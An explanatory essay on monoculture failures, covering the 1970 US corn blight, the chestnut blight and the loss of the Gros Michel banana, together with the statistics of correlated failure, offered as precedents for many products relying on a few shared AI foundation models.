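# Monoculture failures in agriculture, computing and finance as precedents for AI

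## What is a monoculture failure?

A monoculture is a population in which most members share the same trait, component or method. The word comes from farming, where it means a large area planted with a single crop or variety. The term now also covers computers that run the same operating system, investment funds that follow the same strategy, and companies that build on the same artificial intelligence (AI) model. A monoculture failure happens when a weakness in what the members share causes many of them to fail together. In 1970 a fungus spread through the US corn crop because most of the plants shared an inherited trait. Computer worms have spread between machines that shared flaws in Windows, and in August 2007 a group of funds with similar holdings lost money within the same few days.

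Engineers call such an event, in which many units fail at about the same time from one shared cause, a common-mode failure. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), requires only two systems or components to fail in the same manner because of a single event. Under the closely related term "common cause failure", the IEC notes that such failures make redundancy less effective. Suppose a plant has two pumps, each with a one in a hundred chance of failing in an emergency. If the pumps fail independently, the plant loses both in one emergency out of ten thousand. If they fail only because of a design flaw they share, the plant loses both in one emergency out of a hundred, so the second pump adds no protection.

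### Genetic vulnerability

Crop scientists have studied the dangers of uniformity closely, largely because of the 1970 corn epidemic. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) defines a crop as genetically vulnerable when its genetic make-up leaves it uniformly susceptible to a pest, a disease or an environmental hazard, so that a disaster becomes possible. The danger from any hazard increases with how uniform the crop is in the trait that controls its susceptibility and how much land is planted with the susceptible variety. If the hazard is a living thing, the danger also depends on how easily it spreads and whether the environment helps it multiply. A soil fungus that does not travel with seed may evolve a dangerous new form in one field and stay there for decades, whereas a mildew with windborne spores will spread to other fields.

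Uniformity alone does not make a crop vulnerable to disease. Farmers, processors and shoppers want plants that are alike in many ways, most of which make no difference to a fungus. A field of near-identical plants that all resist a disease is safe from it for as long as the resistance lasts. Very different plants are vulnerable together if they share a trait that makes them susceptible, and a single gene often governs such a trait. The National Research Council was most worried about related varieties, sown over large areas season after season, that all depend on the same gene for resistance. A pest then has to overcome only one genotype to reach the whole crop.

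The American chestnut is the standard example of a varied population that shared a fatal trait. The trees differed genetically, and no breeder had reduced their diversity. According to Westbrook, Malukiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic approaches to accelerate American chestnut restoration*, a fungus called *Cryphonectria parasitica* reached North America on imported Asian chestnuts in the late 1800s and spread quickly by airborne spores. By 1950 it had killed billions of trees from Maine to Mississippi and removed the species from the forest canopy it had once dominated. Millions of chestnuts survive as shoots from old roots, but the blight usually kills the shoots before they can reproduce.

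The trees shared a lack of resistance, and variety in height or hardiness did not make up for it. Westbrook and colleagues scored heritable resistance on a scale where 0 is the average of susceptible American chestnuts and 100 is the average of resistant Chinese ones. Of 143 trees with purely American ancestry, seven scored above 50. Even a group of thirty offspring of rare large survivors averaged only 8.5. Part of the difference between the species seems to be chemical. The stems of Chinese chestnuts held 22 times as much lupeol as those of American chestnuts, and lupeol completely stopped the fungus from growing in laboratory cultures.

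The other factors were present too. Don't Move Firewood's *Chestnut Blight* recounts that foresters tried quarantine and destroyed diseased trees, but both measures failed because wind and animals carry the spores and the fungus also lives on oaks, maples and other trees. The National Research Council calls the chestnut case unusual, since genetically varied species rarely collapse like this. The case is still a useful warning against counting differences without checking which ones are relevant to the hazard.

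### The arithmetic of failing together

If each of n units fails with probability p in a given year, the expected number of failures is np, however much the units have in common. The number of failures is a sum of n terms, one for each unit, equal to 1 if the unit fails and 0 if it survives. Each term averages p, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the terms are independent.

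The spread around that average is another matter. It depends on the failure correlation, written ρ (rho), which measures how much more often two units fail together than they would if their failures were independent:

ρ = [P(both fail) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

The term p² is the chance that two independent units both fail. At ρ = 0 the units fail independently, and at ρ = 1 either both fail or neither does. If p = 0.01 per year, both units fail in the same year once in 10,000 years at ρ = 0. At ρ = 0.1 this happens about once in 900 years, or about eleven times as often.

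To get the variance of the total, add up two kinds of contribution. Each of the n units contributes p(1 − p) by itself. Each unit also contributes ρp(1 − p) for every other unit it is paired with, and there are n(n − 1) such pairings. Together:

variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, derive the same expression and list fields where correlated failures matter, including toxicology (affected fetuses in a litter), computer engineering (failed storage nodes) and banking (bad loans). The number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of units, so a correlation that looks negligible between any two units can dominate the behaviour of a large population.

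The table works this out for a hundred units that each have a 1% chance of failing in a year.

| ρ | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Chance of no failures | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 37% | less than 1 in 10 million |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 79% | about 3% |
| 1 | 1 | 9.9 | 99% | 1% (all hundred fail) |

The last two columns of the middle row require an assumption about the shape of the distribution, because p and ρ do not determine it. They are based on the beta-binomial distribution, one of those that Hisakado and colleagues analyse. In this distribution, the failure probability is random, very low in most years and high in a few.

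Correlation makes both years without failures and years with many failures more common, so a long calm record is weak evidence that a monoculture is safe. If units fail independently, at least one fails in nearly two years out of three. At ρ = 0.1, four years out of five pass without a failure, and at ρ = 1 there are on average 99 such years for each year in which every unit fails. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) likewise notes that correlated defaults among borrowers make both unusually low and unusually high default counts more likely.

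Adding more units does not help much when their failures are correlated. A hundred units whose failures have a correlation of 0.1 spread risk about as well as nine independent ones. With a million such units and an average failure rate of 1%, the standard deviation of the share that fails would still be about three percentage points.

So sharing changes the chance of a very bad year without changing the average loss, provided that p stays fixed and losses simply add up. Neither condition always holds. People usually adopt a common variety or program because it is better than what they had, so p may fall even as ρ rises, and the population then has rare large losses instead of frequent small ones. Continuous planting of one variety raises p, because it gives pests more opportunity to evolve. And a hundred failures at once can do more damage than a hundred spread over a century, because no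 healthy neighbours are left to lend seed, staff or money.

### Four routes to joint failure

Different causes can produce the same ρ, and a remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. Four causes account for most of the monoculture failures in farming, computing and finance.

An adaptive exploiter, such as a pathogen, a human attacker or an optimising process, changes in response to what works and may find a weakness that many units share. The past failure rate is then a poor guide to p, because a flaw that no accident would expose in a thousand years can bring down a whole population within days of an exploiter discovering how to use it. That discovery is also worth more when more units share the flaw.

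Joint failure can also happen without an adversary, when a shared component (a gene, a piece of code, a data set, a model or a rule) has an accidental defect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worries about this in the digital control systems of nuclear plants, where a single event may trigger one systematic fault in several systems at once. Unlike metal parts, which wear out at different times, copies of a program all contain the same mistake from the start, and the same input triggers it in each of them. Showing that no such fault exists is hard, and the agency describes the matter as still under discussion.

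A coupling is a link, such as a market price or a network, through which one unit's action harms or triggers others. It can cause a failure even when no unit is defective. If a fund sells shares to reduce its risk, the price falls, other funds with the same shares lose money, and they sell too. Each sale may be sensible on its own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives power blackouts and flash crashes as examples of failures that occur in networks but not in disconnected systems. Similarity makes coupling worse, since units that hold the same things or follow the same rules all push in the same direction. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), on AI agents in financial markets, distinguishes this route from mere correlated error because mistakes can compound over time when agents keep acting on a state that their own actions alter.

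Finally, many decision-makers may make the same error of judgement. Nothing crashes, and the harm can be hard to see. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, one after the other in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own evaluators, or it can use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire takes the next name on a list whose mistakes have already affected the first hire. If it used its own evaluators instead, it would get an independent ranking of the remaining candidates.

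Kleinberg and Raghavan consider two firms that each hire one candidate. They prove that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to adopt whatever the other does, even though the two hires would be better in total if both firms relied on their own people. The proof assumes two things about how rankings go wrong. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either is on average better than its second choice. Second, a firm that hires second does better when the rival that hired first was less accurate. The average result gets worse here without any shock. The rule that sharing leaves the average unchanged fails because the firms compete for the same candidates, so one firm's choice changes who is left for the other.

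Real events often combine routes. A computer worm, for example, needs both a flaw that many machines share and network links to spread between them.

### Why people compare foundation models with crops

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that many products then use or adapt. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term and included the language models BERT and GPT-3 among its examples. Before such models, engineers commonly built a separate system for each task. Now they can adapt one model to many tasks, either by training it further on examples or by giving it written instructions. Both improvements and defects in the shared model can reach every product built on it. Bommasani and colleagues chose the word "foundation" partly because a bad foundation endangers whatever stands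 on it.

Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, although *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that newcomers have produced strong models more cheaply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that a small number of models now underpin applications in fields including healthcare, finance and education, and describes these models as single points of failure. A hospital and a bank may therefore depend on the same model.

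The chestnut is probably a better guide to AI than a field of identical corn, because one has to find out whether products share the one trait that matters. Products that look different may share it, and products built on the same model may differ in it because their makers adapted the model differently. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that decision systems that shared training data reliably produced more similar outcomes, while the effect of sharing a model depended on how the model was adapted.

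## Why did one trait expose most of the US corn crop in 1970?

American farmers in 1970 planted many different corn hybrids from competing seed companies, but most of the hybrids shared one inherited trait that made them susceptible to a new form of a fungus. The companies used the trait because it saved them a great deal of summer labour.

### How seed companies stopped pulling tassels

A corn plant's male part, the tassel at the top, sheds pollen, and its female parts, the silks on the ears below, catch it. To make hybrid seed, a company plants two inbred lines in neighbouring rows and lets one pollinate the other. The mother plants must not pollinate themselves or each other, so workers used to pull off their tassels by hand before they shed pollen. By the end of the 1930s all the corn in the Midwest's Corn Belt was hybrid, according to the University of Wisconsin's *Texas male-sterile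 cytoplasm Corn* (2025), so the companies faced this job every summer. Doyle (1985), in *Altered Harvest*, a book critical of the seed industry, describes the work as slow and expensive. Shike, in *When the Corn Died*, says profit margins on seed were thin.

Breeders avoided the job by using a Texas variety of corn that produced no working pollen. This sterility comes from its cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, which contains the mitochondria that supply the cell with energy. A corn plant gets its cytoplasm from its mother, so a breeder can transfer the Texas cytoplasm to almost any inbred line. The breeder pollinates a Texas cytoplasm plant with the chosen line, pollinates the offspring with the same line, and repeats. Each cross halves the share of nuclear genes that come from the original Texas plant. After six crosses that share is (1/2)⁶, or less than 2%, but all the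 cytoplasm still comes from the Texas plant.

Mother rows with Texas cytoplasm need no detasselling because they produce no pollen, but the farmer's crop needs pollen to set grain. Breeders therefore used father lines with restorer genes in the nucleus, which let the hybrid produce pollen. Schnable Lab's *Cytoplasmic Male Sterility* names two of these genes, *rf1* and *rf2*, and the plant needs a dominant version of both. Other sterile cytoplasms were available, but Shike explains that the Texas one became popular because it stayed sterile in hot weather.

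Seed companies used Texas cytoplasm widely from the early 1960s. By 1970, 85 to 90% of the US corn crop contained it, according to an estimate Bauer made at Purdue University soon afterwards in *The Corn Blight Problem*. In *Diversity* (1974), the plant pathologist J. Artie Browning put the area at about 58 million acres and the number of plants at over a trillion, although Doyle quotes an earlier Browning figure of 46 million acres.

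In the spring of 1970, A. L. Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, wrote that the use of many inbred lines gave the hybrids genetic variability, but that their cytoplasm was "essentially uniform" (quoted in Shike). Counting the hybrids, or even comparing their nuclear genes, would not have revealed this uniformity.

### One protein with two effects

The mitochondria of Texas cytoplasm plants contain a gene, *T-urf13*, that other corn lacks. It arose when parts of two ordinary mitochondrial genes joined. *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* traces about 88% of the gene's sequence to a stretch of DNA that normally codes for no protein. The gene's protein, URF13, sits in the inner membrane of the mitochondrion. In the anthers, where pollen forms, the mitochondria of the cells around the developing pollen degenerate and the pollen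 fails. Four decades after the epidemic, biologists had still not worked out exactly how URF13 causes this.

The rest of the plant grows well enough until race T of the fungus infects it and makes a compound called T-toxin. The toxin binds to URF13, which then forms pores through the inner mitochondrial membrane. A mitochondrion needs a difference in electrical charge across this membrane to produce energy. The pores let charged particles leak through, the difference disappears, and the cell dies. Ordinary corn has no URF13, and its mitochondria are far less sensitive to the toxin. *3-Hydroxypropanoic acid contributing to pollen abortion in ogura cytoplasmic male sterility*, a paper on rapeseed, treats the sterility and the pores as two distinct toxic effects of the same protein.

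Experiments with tissue cultures suggest that breeders could not have kept the sterility and bred out the susceptibility. *A five-base-pair insertion is associated with mutation to male fertility* describes plants regrown from cultured Texas cytoplasm tissue, some of which made fertile pollen again. These fertile plants had also lost their sensitivity to T-toxin. They passed on both changes through the mother, and their mitochondrial DNA had changed, while the researchers found no change in their chloroplast DNA. Restorer genes compensate for the defect in pollen development but leave *T-urf13* in the mitochondria, so the fertile plants in farmers' fields were still susceptible.

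The fungus was already known, and its common form, race O, had caused little damage in the United States. Race T differs in having ten known genes for making T-toxin, in two separate places on its chromosomes. Haridas, González and colleagues (2023), in *T-Toxin Virulence Genes*, sequenced four race T strains from a wide range of places and found the ten genes in the same order and direction in each, which is strong evidence that race T arose only once.

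The genes are probably much older than Texas cytoplasm. Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018), in *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, found related genes clustered together in nine other fungal species. They concluded that the cluster is ancient and that the corn fungus acquired it by horizontal gene transfer, the movement of DNA between species instead of from parent to offspring. The other species probably make somewhat different compounds, and nobody knows which one was the donor or when the transfer happened. Haridas and colleagues leave open whether the fungus gained the genes close to 1970 or race T had been present at low levels until farmers planted enough Texas cytoplasm for it to spread.

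On both accounts, the crop itself contributed to the epidemic. Race T strains are less fit than race O except where Texas cytoplasm corn gives them an advantage, and they vanished from the field once farmers stopped planting it. Race T might have died out without that corn, but in 1970 it had a host in almost every cornfield in the country.

### From Florida to Ontario in one season

A plant disease epidemic needs a susceptible host, a virulent pathogen and suitable weather, and Bauer argues that the 1970 disaster would not have happened if any one had been missing. The fungus does best in warm, damp conditions. Doyle reports that it needs only a thin film of water to enter a leaf, can begin to reproduce within sixty hours and can produce a new generation every ten days. That allows about eighteen generations between late February and late August.

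The first report of 1970 came in February, from near Belle Glade in southern Florida. In May observers found heavy infestations in southern Alabama and Mississippi. By 18 June the disease covered all of Florida and most of Mississippi, and had reached Louisiana and coastal Texas. Farmers further north had planted their corn by then. Moist winds carried huge numbers of spores into Kentucky, Tennessee and eastern Missouri, and later into Illinois, Indiana, Ohio and eastern Iowa.

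Officials were slow to react. On 1 August the US Department of Agriculture was still predicting a record crop of 4.7 billion bushels. A week later it suggested that the disease might cut the harvest by 10%. On 17 August, after newspapers reported blight in Iowa, traders at the Chicago Board of Trade exchanged a one-day record of 193 million bushels, and by the 20th corn futures had risen thirty cents a bushel. For the radio report *Crop seeds, part 1*, Heistad (1984) interviewed an Iowa farmer who had driven around his township with a neighbour that month. Each time they stopped, they walked into the nearest field, and they found blight in every one.

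By late August the disease had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario. Humid weather in early September made it worse in the southern parts of Ohio, Indiana and Illinois. The northeastern states fared better, as did the western Corn Belt, where drought had already held the fungus back.

Terry Williams, a researcher at the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, gave his father enough seed to plant 15 acres near Vincennes, Indiana, with a new hybrid that Pioneer had not yet transferred to Texas cytoplasm. Williams told Shike that the field stood out so clearly from others that farmers drove in from all over to find out what his father had done differently.

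### How much corn did the blight destroy?

Most published estimates of the loss are about 15%, but they compare the harvest with a forecast. According to Bauer, the July forecast was 83.1 bushels per acre, and the December estimate of the actual yield was 71.7. The difference of 11.4 bushels is 13.7% of the forecast, though Bauer gives it as 15%. Total production was about 700 million bushels, or 14.6%, below a forecast of 4.8 billion.

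Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, put the loss at about 16%, or $8 billion in today's dollars. Other estimates are higher, with Heistad giving 20% and Shike 25%. Doyle gives 1.02 billion bushels, which would be more than a fifth of the forecast crop and conflicts with the 15% in the same book. Bauer's figures are the most useful because they show where the estimate comes from.

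Even those figures include the effects of weather. Severe drought in some areas caused part of the shortfall. But Hooker noted that northern states, where the weather was good, had above-normal yields, which offset some of the blight damage in the national average. The loss to the fungus could therefore be smaller or larger than 13.7%.

*Blight is right* (2012), a blog post on crop diversity, reports that 1970 hardly stands out on a chart of US corn yields. The dip is visible once the long-term rise in yields is subtracted, but the 1988 drought and the 1993 floods look worse. Losses in some places were much heavier than the national average. Some southern states lost more than half their corn, and badly drained fields sometimes yielded only 10 or 15 bushels per acre.

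If the blight caused the whole shortfall and harmed only Texas cytoplasm plants, those plants would have lost about 16% of their expected yield on average (13.7% divided by 0.87). Nearly the whole crop was susceptible, but most of the grain survived because plants in dry western fields often escaped the fungus. Failures were highly correlated within a wet district and much less correlated across the country.

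The country could also absorb the loss because it had surplus corn from earlier years and farmers could feed other grains to livestock. The biologist Garrison Wilkes, whom Doyle quotes, pointed out that a similar failure would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from corn.

### Why the warnings changed little

The earliest warnings came from two plant breeders in the Philippines, who reported in 1962 and 1965 that the fungus was badly damaging hybrids with Texas cytoplasm. Doyle dates their first observations to 1957, while Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, dates the discovery of the new form there to 1961. Donald Duvick of Pioneer replied in 1965 that nobody had noticed such a difference in the United States, and suggested that Philippine conditions were exaggerating a slight loss of vigour. Hooker had followed up the reports in 1963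 by testing the same inbred lines in Illinois, with and without Texas cytoplasm, and found no difference. His team did not publish the result, and the test could not have revealed the danger because it did not use race T.

There was also evidence from within the United States. In the autumn of 1967 Gayle Worf, a plant pathologist at the University of Wisconsin, examined a seed producer's corn that had unfamiliar symptoms and traced them to a different fungus, *Phyllosticta*. The disease, yellow leaf blight, spread in the cool, wet spring of 1968. Worf saw that the mother plants in the seed fields, which had Texas cytoplasm, were badly blighted, while the father plants beside them were hardly affected. He and a colleague, Deane Arny, then planted pairs of inbreds that were genetically identical except for their cytoplasm. The plants with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible and the others were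 resistant.

This experiment directly tested the shared component. In the autumn of 1968 Worf presented the results to seed producers and suggested that they return to normal cytoplasm in seed for vulnerable sites. The chief distributor of inbred seed to the trade stood up and attacked the idea. The account of the meeting is Worf's own, from half a century later, but a plant disease journal published the experiment in 1970.

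The industry had understandable reasons to be unmoved. The Wisconsin disease came from another fungus and was worst in cool, wet places, and Worf was asking for only a partial change. Corn also had a reputation for avoiding epidemics. Browning, who worried about uniform crops in general, edited *Disease Consequences of Intensive and Extensive Culture of Field Crops* (Browning, 1969), a report published a few months before the epidemic. Its preface describes corn as "notably free" from extensive epidemics and raises the possibility that corn's American origin protects it.

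Warnings about the fungus that caused the 1970 epidemic came too late to act on. In the late summer and autumn of 1969, ears rotted and stalks fell in scattered fields in Iowa, Illinois and Indiana. Hooker and colleagues had isolated race T by September and identified it as a new strain early in 1970, but by then the seed for the 1970 crop was already in storage. To sell normal seed in 1970, companies had to plan for it before the summer of 1969, and the best American evidence at that point was still Worf's.

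One company, Funk Brothers of Illinois, noticed as early as 1968 that the popular hybrids were becoming more vulnerable to insects and some milder strains of blight, and returned to an older kind of hybrid. A group of Iowa farmers later sued about sixty seed companies, alleging that the companies had known of the susceptibility before 1969 and perhaps as early as 1962. The Iowa Supreme Court dismissed the suit as an improper class action. The individual cases that followed ended in settlements that covered court costs for some farmers but did not establish what the companies had known.

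### Was the epidemic a mistake or bad luck?

The best-known diagnosis is the National Research Council's *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972), a National Academy of Sciences study. In the passages Doyle quotes, it blamed a "quirk in the technology" that had made American corn plants, in one sense, "as alike as identical twins". It found most other major crops similarly uniform and vulnerable, and attributed this to economic and legislative pressures, such as food companies' preference for one kind of crop. In a review of the epidemic published the same year, *The Impacts of the Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemics of 1970-1971*, the plant pathologist A. J. Ullstrup concluded that breeders should never again make a major crop so uniform that one pathogen could threaten all of it.

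Balint-Kurti and Pataky think this version is unfair to the breeders. They call the epidemic an unusual and unlucky consequence of an advance that made seed production more efficient for farmers, and reject the idea that it was a grievous error.

Breeders have a good case that they could not have foreseen the epidemic. Hooker noted in 1971 that nuclear genes determine resistance in almost all other plant diseases, so breeders had no reason to suspect the cytoplasm. Two respected scientists had looked into the Philippine reports and found nothing wrong in the United States. And no one could have predicted the specific event that produced race T, the arrival of a set of foreign toxin genes in a minor fungus.

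Luck is a weaker explanation for the scale of the epidemic. Condon and colleagues point out that a second fungus with the same specificity for Texas cytoplasm, *Phyllosticta*, appeared at about the same time, and that the two did not exchange toxin genes at the time of the epidemic. One such fungus might be chance, but two within a few years suggest that tens of millions of acres of Texas cytoplasm were selecting for any fungus that could exploit it. This remains an inference until someone finds out how each fungus acquired its toxin. Breeders could not have known when a suitable pathogen would appear, but they could have kept more of the crop on normal cytoplasm without knowing that.

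Browning recalled a precedent from the 1940s, when a new group of oat varieties with a common parent, Victoria, came to occupy 98% of Iowa's oat acreage. They resisted the diseases breeders were targeting, but a previously unknown fungus attacked them with a toxin highly specific to those varieties. Browning believed the corn disaster might not have happened if breeders had learned from the oats.

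Only diversity in the relevant trait would have helped, as with the chestnut, and *Blight is right* notes that corn had almost none. The standard moral, that the crop needed more genetic diversity, is therefore too general. Browning wanted to return to the overall diversity of about 1960, and cited the 1972 report's observation that all the serious, widespread corn epidemics had occurred since then: two diseases in 1964, yellow leaf blight in 1968 and southern corn leaf blight in 1970. But Texas cytoplasm made corn vulnerable to the last two, so they are evidence against that trait more than against a narrow gene pool.

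Using a second cytoplasm on a good share of the acreage would have protected that share, but seed companies would have had to pull tassels again. Competition made this difficult, because a company that went back to detasselling had to pay for all the extra labour, while much of the benefit of a safer national crop would go to farmers and rival firms. The company would profit from the investment only if disaster struck, as Funk Brothers did. In October 1970, while its competitors scrambled for resistant seed, Funk Brothers announced a 17% price rise on its new hybrid.

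## Why was the Gros Michel banana lost to world trade?

From the late nineteenth century until about 1960, the banana export trade relied almost entirely on one variety, Gros Michel, whose plants were all copies of each other. A soil fungus killed them and stayed in the ground so long that exporters could not replant Gros Michel on the same land, so for decades they moved to uninfected land. When that ran short, they replaced Gros Michel with Cavendish, another group of near-identical plants, which a different strain of the fungus is now killing.

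### A crop without seeds

Edible bananas develop fruit without pollination. Most have three sets of chromosomes instead of two, and three sets cannot pair up evenly when the plant makes pollen and egg cells. The fruit is therefore soft and almost seedless, so growers plant a piece of the underground stem or one of the shoots (suckers) that grow from it. Each new plant is a clone of the old one.

Gros Michel suited exporters very well. In *Panama Disease*, the plant pathologist Ploetz (2005) describes huge bunches of large, tasty fruit, tough enough to travel without packaging. Workers loaded whole bunches onto railway cars and steamships, and the bananas stayed on the stem until a shopkeeper sold them. Bananas became cheaper and more plentiful as railways and faster ships spread, and by 1905 Americans regarded them as "the poor man's fruit". Ploetz puts the number of banana varieties at about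 1,000, in 50 subgroups, in the second part of *Panama Disease* (2005), but a replacement for Gros Michel had to survive the same journey and please the same shoppers.

Breeding a disease-resistant replacement was slow because the parents were nearly sterile. Gros Michel sets a few seeds when pollinated by hand, and Cavendish normally sets none. Breeders have to pollinate thousands of bunches, press the ripe fruit to find the seeds, and raise the embryos in a laboratory. The primitive bananas that carry disease resistance usually have poor fruit, so breeders need several generations to improve the fruit while keeping the resistance. The final variety must be sterile again, or its fruit will contain seeds.

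The first breeding programme began in Trinidad in 1922 and aimed to replace Gros Michel. In 1928 it released a hybrid, I.C.2, as resistant to the fungus. I.C.2 later succumbed in Honduras because the breeders' tests had not allowed for differences between strains of the fungus.

### How the fungus takes over a field

The fungus *Fusarium oxysporum* f. sp. *cubense* causes Fusarium wilt, or Panama disease. Plant pathologists divide the fungus into races according to the bananas they attack, and race 1 destroyed the Gros Michel plantations. *Fusarium wilt of banana*, a guide from the agricultural research organisation Alliance Bioversity International and CIAT, describes how the fungus infects a plant. Substances that seep from banana roots make spores in the soil germinate. The fungus enters through root tips and wounds, crosses the outer root and reaches the xylem, the vessels that carry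 water up the plant. It produces more spores there, and the sap carries them upward to start new colonies.

The plant defends itself by plugging its own vessels with gums and gels. Resistant varieties do this soon enough to trap the fungus low in the plant (Ploetz, 2015, *Fusarium Wilt of Banana*). In susceptible varieties, the fungus has already moved past the point where the plugs form. The fungus and gum together then cut off the water supply. The leaves turn yellow and collapse, starting with the oldest, and the plant dies. By then, the infection may already have spread to its suckers through the tissue that connects them.

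Suckers less than four or five months old show no symptoms, so companies unknowingly planted infected ones. After an American scientist proved in 1919 that the disease was infectious, the companies took planting material from healthy parts of a field, threw out discoloured pieces and often washed the rest in fungicide. They still could not establish a plantation free of the fungus, which also travels in river water and on tools and boots.

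The fungus typically survives in soil for twenty years without bananas, and scientists have reported survival for forty. It forms thick-walled resting spores, but Ploetz doubts that these could last for decades and thinks it more likely that the fungus lives in the roots of weeds without harming them. Either way, growing other crops for a few years did not rid the land of the fungus, and any Gros Michel replanted there died too.

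Growing one variety made the losses worse. According to Ploetz, small farmers who mix several kinds of banana with other crops typically suffer moderate losses, while the fungus usually devastates a monoculture of susceptible plants. Large plantations probably also moved more machinery, water and planting material around, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of monoculture.

### Seventy years of moving on

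Scientists first described the disease in Australia in the 1870s. Losses in Central America began in 1890 in Costa Rica and Panama, according to *New Geographical Insights of the Latest Expansion of Fusarium oxysporum f.sp. cubense*, and growers in Africa, the Caribbean and South America soon reported the disease too. The companies responded by acquiring more land. They cleared rainforest from well-drained river soils, planted Gros Michel, and moved on when the fungus made a plantation unprofitable. *Worse Comes to Worst*, a paper on the disease, points out that this did not stop the epidemic, because infected planting material carried the fungus to the new land.

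By 1933 the governor of Jamaica thought it was only a matter of time before Gros Michel was destroyed on the island. He thought the island's industry depended on finding "an immune variety which also fulfills market requirements". The trade still used Gros Michel for almost thirty more years.

The losses were greatest towards the end. Between 1940 and 1960 the disease took 30,000 hectares in the Ulua Valley of Honduras. Within a decade it wiped out operations of 4,000 hectares in Suriname and 6,000 hectares around Quepos in Costa Rica. Ploetz estimates total losses up to 1960 at about $400 million, or at least $2.3 billion in 2000 dollars. That includes the cost of establishing plantations but not lost income, unemployment or abandoned villages. In the later review, Ploetz converts figures that R. H. Stover published in 1962 to at least $2 billion in 2005 dollars.

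In the early 1950s the United Fruit Company, the best known of the exporters, hired Stover, a Canadian plant pathologist, to find a way to manage the disease. He introduced the practice of flooding fields to cleanse the soil. By then the fungus had infested most of the best banana soils, and clean virgin land was becoming rare.

### The switch to Cavendish

The trade survived because a resistant banana, the Cavendish, already existed. Cavendish plants were growing as curiosities in British botanical gardens, and United Fruit had some in its collection in Honduras. They produced well in soils where Gros Michel had died, and exporters switched to them from the mid-1900s, mostly around 1960.

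Banana companies were slow to replace the Gros Michel, probably because moving a plantation was cheaper than changing the product while there was forest left to clear. The cost of converting was also immediate for each company, whereas the land would run out only later. Ploetz notes that the Gros Michel trade stayed highly profitable for decades after the disease appeared, and names the scarcity of clean, good soil as a deciding factor in its end.

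Switching to Cavendish was expensive because the fruit needs much gentler handling, and exporters could no longer load bare bunches onto a ship. On a modern plantation, overhead cables carry each bunch to a packing plant, where workers cut it into clusters called hands. They soak the hands in water to remove the latex that oozes from the cut and can spoil the fruit's appearance, then spray them with fungicide and box them. Refrigerated trucks take the boxes to the port, and the fruit usually leaves within 48 hours of harvest. *Ex Ante Assessment of Returns on Research Investments*, a study of the economics of banana research, observes that this supply chain now depends completely on the requirements of Cavendish. Exporters would have to rebuild it for a successor that needed different handling.

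Gros Michel still exists, although people often say it went extinct. *Fusarium Tropical Race 4 in Latin America and the Caribbean* includes it among the bananas that the region's farmers still grow for income and food. Healthy plants grow well in soil free of the Fusarium fungus, but exporters could no longer grow the banana year after year on the scale that world trade required.

### A different fungus

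After the switch to Cavendish, Fusarium wilt stopped being a problem for the tropical export trade. Research on it declined sharply, and the companies turned to leaf diseases. Cavendish also spread into local markets and now makes up about half of all bananas grown.

Early outbreaks of Fusarium wilt killed Cavendish plants in subtropical places such as South Africa and the Canary Islands, but scientists attributed this to cold, which weakens the plants. In Queensland, winter reduced photosynthesis in one Cavendish variety by 75%. Scientists attributed rare cases in the tropics to volcanic ash and waterlogged soil. These explanations still seem sound for those outbreaks, but they made it easier to overlook a more serious one that appeared in Cavendish in Taiwan in the late 1960s. Scientists identified its cause, tropical race 4 (TR4), only in 1994.

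Stover warned in 1986 that a tropical race of the Panama disease fungus able to attack Cavendish could devastate the industry. In the early 1990s, Cavendish plants began to die in good soil and warm weather on new plantations in Sumatra and peninsular Malaysia that grew fruit for Japan and the Middle East.

Genetic evidence suggests that race 4 did not evolve from race 1 to overcome the new variety. In *Accessory genes in tropical race 4 contributed to the recent resurgence*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared the genomes of 35 strains from around the world. All 19 race 4 strains belonged to one lineage with its own origin. The strains of races 1 and 2 fell into two other groups, both closely related to *Fusarium* strains that attack other plants. TR4 probably comes from Indonesia or Malaysia.

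TR4 also causes much more severe disease in Cavendish than race 1 does. When Ma and colleagues infected plants, disease severity averaged 0.15 for race 1 and 3.2 for TR4. TR4 carries extra genes at the ends of some chromosomes, and when the researchers disabled one of these genes, either *SIX1a* or *SIX4*, the fungus did significantly less damage.

As late as 1990, scientists took the success of Cavendish in old Gros Michel soils as a sign that the fungus there could not mutate to attack it. They may well have been right about race 1, but they were wrong to treat that success as evidence that Cavendish was safe from Fusarium wilt in general, because on the American plantations it had been exposed to only some of the world's strains. I.C.2 had failed for much the same reason. Exporters cannot go back to Gros Michel, because TR4 kills it as well.

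### From Asia to Ecuador

The number of countries with TR4 has risen from 16 to 26 since 2018, according to the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT. The fungus reached Latin America, the main exporting region, in 2019, when Colombia reported it. It has since affected at least 20 large export farms there. Peru followed in 2021, and more than 1,000 small organic growers in its Piura region now have the disease on their farms. Venezuela detected the fungus in 2023, and plantations in three states are infected.

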